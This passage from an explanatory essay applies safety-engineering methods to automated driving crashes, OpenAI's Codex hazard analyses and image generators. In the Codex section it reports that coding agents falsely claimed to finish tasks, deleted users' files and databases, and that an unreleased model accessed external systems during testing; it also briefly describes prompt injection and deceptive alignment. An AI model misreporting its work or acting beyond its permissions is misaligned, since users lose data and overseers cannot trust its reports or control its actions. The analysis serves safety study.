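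How fast area 3 shrinks depends on how many kinds of situation it contains. Suppose a car meets an unknown hazardous situation once every 10,000 miles. If there are only ten kinds, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, a million miles of testing will almost certainly reveal all ten. If there are a thousand kinds, each occurring once every ten million miles, the same testing will reveal about 95 of them. If engineers fix all 95, the car will still meet an unknown one about every 11,000 miles. Engineers can tell which case they are in by counting repeats during testing. With ten kinds, each will occur about ten times, whereas with a thousand, nearly every unknown situation the car meets will be of a new kind.

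ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, extends both standards to components that use machine learning. Developers turn the safety requirements for the whole car into requirements for the learned component and its data. They treat the data set much like a part of the design. They specify, collect and label it, check it for gaps, and consider what harm each gap could cause. They also monitor the component once it is in use. This partly answers the complaint in TR 5469 that a neural network has no specification to trace its behaviour back to. A reviewer can check whether the developers required pictures of people pushing bicycles across the road at night, far from any crossing, but that requirement will exist only if somebody thought of the situation.

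### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Uber had not designed for this situation and may not have thought of it.

The sensors had detected her in good time. Radar first picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Even with Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it needed only about 40 metres to stop. The trouble lay in what the software did with the detections, which the NTSB investigators reconstructed from the car's records:

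| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
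| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It could predict that an object would cross the road away from a crossing only if it kept classifying that object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The investigators said this was because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

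The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. By the end of the delay, a collision was unavoidable, and in that case the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The car was still going 39 mph just before it hit her. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so even a flawless ISO 26262 analysis could have missed this accident.

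Most of the decisive steps followed rules that engineers had written, rather than resulting from the unpredictability of machine learning. The engineers had designed the system to discard the tracking history, treat unknown objects as stationary and wait a second before braking. Anyone with access to the design could have asked what would happen if a person crossed in the wrong place, which is an ordinary event.

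The crash involved other failures besides identification. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's inattention. She had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber was relying on her as the main safeguard. It had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software drove, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also listed inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had an operator in the car because it knew in general that its software would make mistakes, but it had no adequate safeguard against this mistake.

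Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, some 560,000 miles in total, but this situation had still not been listed and fixed.

### San Francisco, 2023

The second case involved a driverless car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the robotaxi couldn't stop in time and hit her as well. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following San Francisco accident, Cruise recalls 950 of its robotaxis* (2023).

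Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because a car that stays in the traffic lane may cause another crash. Cruise had evidently prepared for collisions, but not adequately for one that left someone under the car. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, Cruise told the agency that the car might wrongly pull over if it had hit someone who was low on the ground in front of it. As at Moerdijk, a protective response made the accident worse in a situation that its designers had not allowed for.

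California regulators suspended Cruise's licence, and the company paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. All of them had the defect because they ran the same software, so leaving a driving situation off the list affects the whole fleet at once.

### How many miles are enough

Both companies could have pointed to a lot of uneventful driving beforehand. Risk analysts can calculate fairly exactly how much reassurance that offers.

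Let p be the chance of some event, such as a fatal crash, in any one mile. If the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without the event is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the company needs a record so clean that it would turn up at most 5% of the time if the rate were p or worse:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p.

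The same formula gave the 150 years of operation for the reactor's valve controller (3/0.02). For Uber's Tempe route, even if no serious accident had happened in those 560,000 miles, we could conclude only that the serious accident rate was below about one in 187,000 miles.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, twelve and a half years. If there is one fatal crash, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7, and the fleet needs 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at that rate means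 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Less severe accidents are more common, so it takes far fewer miles to say something about them. The formula also depends on assumptions that are easy to forget. The rate has to stay the same throughout, although developers keep changing the software. The miles have to resemble those the car will drive later. They also have to be independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same program and several can meet the same roadworks on the same night. (The formula works for any rare failure, including a language model's, with much the same conditions attached.)

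### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, because Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate includes rural roads and freeways that differ a good deal from city streets.

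The combined category, crashes with a serious injury or worse, is more informative. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes (95%) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which implies about 3 crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With three events, the factor of 3 in the formula becomes about 7.8, so the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, about seven times as high. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians.

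The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three of them, because there were none, and the zero-event bound shows how different those three results are:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
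| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is strong, but the Austin result is only just better than the benchmark. Waymo has had no serious crash in Atlanta so far, but that could be the case even if it were less safe than human drivers.

These are Waymo's own comparisons, though they are based on crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The method comes from papers by the company's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo notes that the papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It also acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so this could bias the result in either direction, depending on when the robotaxis drive. The serious-crash benchmark leaves out human crashes that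 nobody reported to the police, which if anything understates the human crash rate. But Waymo counts a robotaxi crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that says so, so it could miss some. If it had missed as many serious crashes as it counted, the reduction would still be about 90%.

The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Researchers went through the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was much smaller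 in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%). In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to report it. No other company volunteers it, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the rest of the industry. The institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

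Unlike the reactor calculation, which covered only the listed scenarios, Waymo's measured crash rate includes every crash that happened, whether or not anyone had foreseen it. For harms common enough to count, a company can therefore analyze the risk correctly even if its list of situations is incomplete. But it can't tell from the rate which situations are still missing, or whether one of them is rare but severe.

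### What the recalls revealed

Recalls have revealed some of the missing situations. Stopping for a school bus is surely on every developer's list, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for one and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault followed an August 2025 change to how the software predicts what other road users will do. An older feature made the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and with the new predictions, a stopped car sometimes registered that it was in the school bus's way. The software used before the change seems not to have had this fault.

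Each part had a sensible purpose, but together they created the hazard. In the terms of ISO 21448, an update moved a familiar situation from area 1 to area 3 without any change on the road. The miles Waymo had driven before the update were therefore poor evidence of how its vehicles would behave around school buses afterwards. No collision resulted, so injury statistics would not have revealed the fault either. Waymo detected the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September and had updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

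The update may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo had finished installing it. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March.

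Flooding was a simpler case and was probably already on the list. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and the car slowed down but kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the operational design domain the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. A company that owns all its cars can make such a change within hours, without first understanding the fault.

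Roadworks on freeways have been harder to deal with. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June. The zero-event bound assumes that events are independent, and clusters like those in April and May make that assumption doubtful.

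In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and gives the number of recalled vehicles as 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

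A driving instructor would expect all of these situations. A worksheet for Waymo could have had rows for school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers and still have missed most of the faults, because the faults were more specific than the rows. The reactor team had the same difficulty with the learned controller. Waymo's good crash statistics don't make up for these omissions on freeways, because its human benchmark covers only surface streets.

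## OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of a code-writing model

In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that it had trained further on public code. Codex completed whatever a programmer had started to write. This purpose was narrower than a chatbot's, but programmers write code for dating sites, hospitals and missiles. So OpenAI could not state where Codex would be used in the way that the developer of a driverless car can state where the car may drive.

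OpenAI summarised a hazard analysis of the model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the full method, which adapts a US military standard for system safety.

### Boundary and capability tests

The analysis used the Codex API, a service that returns code in response to a customer's prompt, as its reference point. It covered only the generation of code and text, not other tasks such as classification. It also included downstream effects, such as those that follow when a programmer puts a faulty suggestion into software that other people use.

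OpenAI tested Codex before looking for hazards, because a conventional assessment assumes that people already know roughly what the machine can do, and nobody yet knew that about Codex. In tests with increasingly demanding specifications, Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced correct code for processes that run at the same time and have to coordinate. It could often write a single function or module, but the requirements for an aircraft were far beyond it.

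These results described Codex's output but did not give error rates. An expert had to interpret the output, and a single word in the prompt often determined whether the code was correct. The tests were therefore much more useful for assessing whether Codex could cause a particular harm than for estimating how often it would.

### From a buggy prompt to a rating

OpenAI's researchers defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and "consequential error", which means misleading people or institutions in a way that makes someone's life worse. They looked for hazards under broad headings such as applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), product design, law, security and economic effects. The resulting list includes hazards as varied as insecure code, biased code, programmers who stop checking the output, breaches of export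 controls and lost jobs.

Each hazard got a number for severity and a letter for probability. Death counts as catastrophic, whether one person dies or a million. Critical covers injuries that put several people in hospital, as well as consequential errors that affect many people. Major covers an injury or an error that affects a few, and minor means no lasting harm. The combination determines what the company should do:

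| | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Managers review |
| Probable (B) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Managers review |
| Occasional (C) | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| Remote (D) | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Managers review | Accept |
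| Improbable (E) | Managers review | Managers review | Managers review | Accept |

One of the hazards listed under alignment was that Codex tends to continue bugs in the code it is given. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to improve old code that contains a mistake she hasn't noticed. Codex adds code with further defects, she accepts it, and the people who use her software lose their privacy or security. OpenAI rated this hazard 2B, critical and probable, which meant stopping operations according to its own table.

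OpenAI then proposed controls: tools that scan code for security flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these in place, it rated the hazard 2C, so senior managers could accept it. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, and human evaluation were supposed to confirm that the controls worked.

Permission to operate thus depends on the step from B to C, and the authors gave no measurement to support it. They presented the worksheet as a simplified illustration and said that the effect of each control was still an open question. Another row is odder. It concerns states or political groups using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, which the authors rated 1E because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. After adding rate limits and a restriction on helper functions they changed this to 3E, although limiting the number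 of requests doesn't make a weapon less deadly. (It also makes no difference to the decision, since managers review both.)

### What the list caught and what it missed

The bug-copying hazard proved real and has persisted through several generations of models. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can explore a project, edit its files and run commands. They removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known security flaw and asked an agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. They then ran the completed code on an input known to trigger the flaw.

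All five models did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Warning the agents not to copy bugs helped but didn't solve the problem. When asked to review their own vulnerable solutions, the agents found the flaw in about 70% of cases.

The 2022 team had therefore identified the hazard correctly. But the new experiment can't confirm the letter B, because Sun and colleagues chose tasks where a bad example was available to copy. Other studies of insecure AI-written code give very different frequencies depending on what they count:

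- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Pearce and colleagues that about 40% of completions by Copilot, the coding assistant built on Codex, were vulnerable in security-relevant scenarios.
- *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of public repositories by Schreiber and Tippe, in which 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files had at least one detectable weakness.
- *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of the agent-written changes it examined left the number of vulnerabilities in the project the same, so at most 1.47% increased it.

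In a later paper, Khlaaf defined "occasional" as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. On that scale, the last figure would make insecure code occasional at most, while the other two are above the "occasional" range. A probability class means little unless the assessors specify whether they are counting completions, files or changes to a project, which they didn't do in the 2022 worksheet.

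The hazard nicknamed "falling asleep at the wheel" in OpenAI's analysis also appeared. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites Ji and colleagues, who found that developers skip reviews and rate AI-written code as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary.

By 2025 OpenAI was using the name Codex for an agent, and OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers four risks specific to that agent. Two of them, coding mistakes and malicious requests, were familiar. A third was that the agent falsely claims to have finished a task. The 2022 list had included a similar risk, code that looks right but doesn't do the job, but the old Codex couldn't report on its own work. In tests with obstacles such as missing files, the new agent correctly admitted failure 15% of the time before OpenAI trained it to do so and 85% afterward.

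The fourth risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The 2022 analysis did not include this hazard. It considered hostile prompts, but only from the user.

The 2022 analysis also didn't list deletion of the user's data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that an agent told to "clean the folder" may destroy work, and that Codex models were more likely to attempt this when they came across edits by the user. The analysis also omitted hazards arising within OpenAI itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during OpenAI's internal cyber testing.

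These omissions are understandable, because the Codex of 2022 returned text, and nothing happened until a person ran it. The new hazards arose when OpenAI gave its models new permissions, such as running commands and connecting to the internet. The paper recommended continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities, which would show that it had become better at coding. To find the new hazards, somebody would also have had to repeat the hazard analysis whenever the product got a new permission.

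### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf, first author on the 2022 paper, criticised its approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023). She argued that the framework's sources of hazards were too general to support a systematic search, and that it was unclear how to apply the framework across many applications. Her larger objection was that hazards depend on where and how people use a system. General-purpose models have so many uses, she wrote, that assessing their risks is "intractable" without defined operating conditions.

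She drew a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. The comparison is good but imperfect, because regulators also certify engines separately from the aircraft that will carry them. However, an engine's certificate includes operating limits, so the example supports assessing a component by itself only when somebody can state its limits.

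Khlaaf proposed borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Assessors would define the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem enters, the groups legally protected from discrimination, and the assets at stake. They would then consider how these interact. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents darker skin poorly. The hazard is that the classifier is more likely to miss a cancer in a patient who isn't white.

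Her proposal mainly improves risk identification. She treated estimating likelihood as outside the paper's scope because the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

### Assessing each deployment

One answer to the objection, which Khlaaf herself recommends, is to assess each intended use separately. OpenAI's 2025 agent shows that this can work. While working, it ran in an isolated container with no internet access, and its developers could say fairly precisely what that ruled out. The same model would pose different hazards in other settings. With network access, OpenAI noted, a mistake could flood a website with requests or destroy a remote database. On a user's own computer, a mistake could delete local files.

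The method is still a lot of work, even for one deployment. Counting only the top level of Khlaaf's lists, there are 17 application areas, 8 kinds of people, 6 points of entry, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, or about 109,000 combinations. Choosing one application reduces this to about 6,400. Most of these will be irrelevant, and a competent team would dismiss many of them in groups.

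A more serious problem is that an assessment applies only while the conditions it assumes stay in force. Customers asked for internet access, and OpenAI later let them switch it on for each project. Users who run the agent on their own computers can also approve commands outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that normally contains it. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported losing nearly every file on a Mac and, in another case, a production database. All the reported deletions happened with full access and no sandbox. These are users' accounts, not the findings of an investigation, but they fit the hazards OpenAI had described for less restricted deployments. An assessment of the sandboxed product would have been correct but would not have covered these deletions.

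Some risks also arise outside any deployment that someone would assess. A criminal who uses a model to break into a company won't do a risk assessment first, and the model that accessed external systems during OpenAI's tests had no customers yet.

### Assessing dangerous capabilities

The other answer is to look for capabilities that would be dangerous whatever the model's official purpose, so that developers can test one model instead of thousands of uses. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses whole models that meet legal definitions, including some it uses only internally. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also asked the US Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory, capability-based safety rules.

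GPT-5.3-Codex is a fair test of this answer. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that they required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as having "High" cyber capability and added safeguards, without having to list every use of the model.

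However, OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient to show the capability, because the benchmarks lack features such as active defenders and the clutter of a real network. It applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the capability. That seems a sensible precaution, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely an attack is.

A capability is not dangerous in every deployment. A model with expert hacking skills, for example, generally can't break into a bank without a network connection. The claim that a capability is dangerous regardless of deployment is more plausible for a model that a company sells widely, because some customer will probably supply whatever the model lacks.

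The approach also misses ordinary hazards. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could often recognise the flaws they had just written, so a test of their security skills would have been falsely reassuring about their coding habits. The risk of file deletion also depends mostly on what a model tends to do and what it has permission to do. OpenAI uses both approaches. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treats cyberattacks as a matter of capability and covers sandboxing and data loss separately. This combination is better than either approach alone, but someone still has to work out which hazards neither part covers.

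### Safety cases

The same disagreement affects safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them later, and since 2024 researchers have tried to write them for the most advanced AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks.

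In established practice, engineers start from the system's hazards, and the safety case records how they handled each one, from early design until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to start from a finished model and its dangerous capabilities, then argue that it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because its test flights ended without a crash.

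Their criticism applies most clearly to arguments from inability, which claim that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm. The 1E rating for weapons in 2022 rested on such an argument, namely that Codex could handle only narrow and tightly specified tasks. The argument may have been right at the time, but a safety case built on it would need replacing as soon as the model improved. It no longer holds for agents that write whole web applications from a specification. The weapons hazard may still be improbable, but that rating would now need a different justification.

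Starting from catastrophic capabilities can also exclude lesser harms. Feakins and colleagues note that an influential framework by Clymer and others considers only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it reaches that threshold. The ISO definition counts any potential source of harm as a hazard, so such a model qualifies well before then.

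Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision people have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that AI safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, including evidence about the choice of training data and the organisation's own decisions.

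Their own example shows how hard it is to start from hazards when analysing a general-purpose model. It covers two "hazardous events", deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developers' goals) and "CBRN capabilities" (the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons). Neither is an event in the ISO sense, and the second is a capability. An event would be, for example, a particular group using the model's advice to make a nerve agent. To describe that, the assessors would have to say who has access to the model and what they can do with it.

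## An image generator examined with FMEA and STPA

Khlaaf complained that the headings in OpenAI's Codex analysis, such as "security" and "economic effects", were too general to guide a systematic search for hazards. FMEA and STPA, two methods from conventional engineering, give analysts much more specific guidance. FMEA examines a system part by part or step by step, while STPA covers both the technology and the people and companies that control it.

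*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. It focuses mainly on social harms, such as fake sexual images of real people or a tool that works badly for some cultures. Engineers developed both methods for hazards such as crashes and explosions, and the team left them unchanged to see whether they would also help with social harms.

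### How the study worked

The team first collected information from people who knew the technology. Fifteen artists from six countries, all of whom had used text-to-image models in their work, took part in workshops. Eight industry specialists who had developed or evaluated such models gave hour-long interviews. The team then chose three stages to analyse:

- preparing the training data;
- combining the image model with other models in a public demo;
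- using the demo, with a filmmaker who needs a storyboard for a client as the example.

The lead author applied both methods to each stage. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72 hours. Three co-authors commented on the drafts. Four members of the team had used the methods before, in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The team called the result a proof of concept rather than a complete analysis.

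None of the three stages is the image model itself. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to break the model's architecture into components or to draw it as a set of controls. Their difficulty supports the claim that a neural network has no parts with separate failure modes.

### FMEA and its scores

An analyst using FMEA lists the functions of a system or the steps of a process and identifies the ways each could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst describes the effect and rates its severity from 1 to 10, then names a cause and rates how often it occurs. The analyst also notes how people would detect the failure and rates how hard that would be, with 10 for a failure they would probably miss. The analyst multiplies the three ratings, as Chambers did for the factory vehicle, to get the risk priority number, and teams address the failures with the highest numbers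 first.

For the data stage, the team took its steps from public documentation for Parti, a Google model. Six filters remove sensitive data, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, captions that don't match their pictures, and captions that consist mostly of numbers. A filter may do nothing, do too little, do too much or do something unintended. Working through these possibilities gave 22 failure modes, of which 12 had clear social or ethical implications. The filter for sensitive data produced these three:

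| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data removed | Nobody required a filter | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Some sensitive data left in | Wrong threshold | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Harmless data removed too, leaving too little for training | Wrong threshold | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The missing filter is the most severe failure but gets the lowest score. This is partly reasonable, because a team that checks its data before training should easily notice that nobody has filtered it. But the order also depends on the occurrence ratings, which were the analysts' own judgements. If the missing filter's occurrence rating were 6 instead of 4, it would score 120 and rank above excessive filtering. If each occurrence rating could be anything from 2 to 9, the three scores could range from 40 to 180, from 90 to 405 and from 32 to 144, so any of the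 three failures could come first.

In a car factory, records of past failures narrow that range, but for a training set it isn't clear what to count. A company may prepare only a few large data sets a year, so there aren't many occasions when a threshold could be set wrongly. The ratings are also only ranks, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 80.

Severity ratings can be just as debatable. For the demo's prompt filter, the analysts gave a 6 to letting inappropriate language through and a 7 to rejecting harmless prompts. An artist whose prompts keep getting rejected might agree, but someone worried about what strangers will do with the demo would probably reverse the two ratings.

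The failure modes listed in the rows are more useful than their scores. One that the team had not seen discussed publicly was that the filter for non-English text might remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished model might not understand prompts from artists in those groups. A developer can act on this without knowing how often it happens, for example by looking through a sample of the text the filter removed.

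### STPA in four steps

Leveson proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, after complex software had made it less useful to look for failing components one at a time. Analysts using STPA start with the outcomes they want to avoid and work back to the causes.

**Losses and hazards.** In STPA, a loss means losing anything that the people involved value. Rismani and colleagues derived six losses from the workshops and interviews: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. This definition is narrower than ISO's "source of potential harm". They named three hazards for the public demo: the system produces an image that doesn't match the prompt, no image, or an unsafe image.

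The list of losses has a serious gap. Suppose somebody uses the demo to make a fake sexual image of a woman he knows. The analysts linked unsafe images to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation, and by reputation they meant that of the artist or the company. None of these describes what happens to the woman. The losses came from artists and developers, and nobody spoke for the people who might appear in the pictures. Analysts trace everything in the later steps back to the losses, so a victim they leave out here is easy to overlook for the rest of the analysis. (The FMEA does mention sexual images made without consent, as an effect of poor filtering.)

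**Control structure.** The analyst next draws a diagram of controllers and the things they control, with control actions running downwards and feedback running upwards. Each controller has a process model, an internal representation of what it controls, which may be wrong. In the diagram for the demo, a product team and a responsible ML team, which looks after the ethics and safety of machine learning, are above a prompt filter, the image model and a filter for finished images. The teams have six control actions between them. They set a threshold for each filter, design new versions of each filter, choose the model's design settings and restrict what the model may generate.

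**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst checks every arrow in the diagram against these possibilities. The study's entries include:

| Control action | How it is unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
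| Responsible ML team sets a threshold for the prompt filter | Not taken, so an old threshold stays in place | No image, or an unsafe one |
| Product team restricts what the model may generate | Taken too strictly | No image of the kind the user wants |
| Responsible ML team tells the product team how to filter the training data | Too late | Poor, harmful or unrepresentative training data |
| Filmmaker enters prompts | Stops too soon, after a few bad results | No video for the client |

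**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. The responsible ML team may send its filtering requirements late because it has too many reviews to do at once, or because the product team didn't explain what the product was for. There may be no policy on what the requirements should contain. Everyone may also assume that the launch date takes precedence, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. In another scenario, the product team adjusts the image model but never sees what the image filter blocks, so it doesn't learn which unsafe pictures the model tends to make. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives a fuller account of the same case.

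The decision to launch is not one of the six control actions, although several of the scenarios depend on a deadline. An analyst could add a manager who can release or postpone the demo. Releasing it before the new filters are ready would be a "too early" unsafe control action. The manager might not have been told the filter test results, or might believe last year's filters are good enough. The company could respond with a rule that nobody may launch the demo until the responsible ML team has approved the thresholds for this particular product. STPA analysts call such a rule a safety requirement.

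### What each method missed

Across the three stages, the analysts listed 47 failure modes with FMEA (22, 14 and 11) and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA (22, 16 and 9). The equal totals are a coincidence and don't mean much, because a demo that takes too long to produce a picture counts the same as a filter that removes a community's vocabulary.

Some problems, such as the one with new English words, appeared on both lists. Late requirements and missing feedback between teams appeared only on the STPA list. The analysts also used STPA to examine the filmmaker's client, who might give vague instructions or change the brief late.

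FMEA produced some more specific technical failures, such as the slow demo and a prompt filter that may work for English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters. The STPA entries that the paper gives for the same stage are less specific. They include filters that block too much and "inappropriate" thresholds, without specifying what an inappropriate threshold would let through.

Some of this difference comes from how the analysts set up the exercise. The six steps in their FMEA of the data stage were all filters. If they had added a seventh step, "the responsible ML team sends its requirements", they would almost certainly have noticed that the requirements could arrive late. STPA makes that step harder to forget because the analyst has to put the teams in the diagram before looking for unsafe actions.

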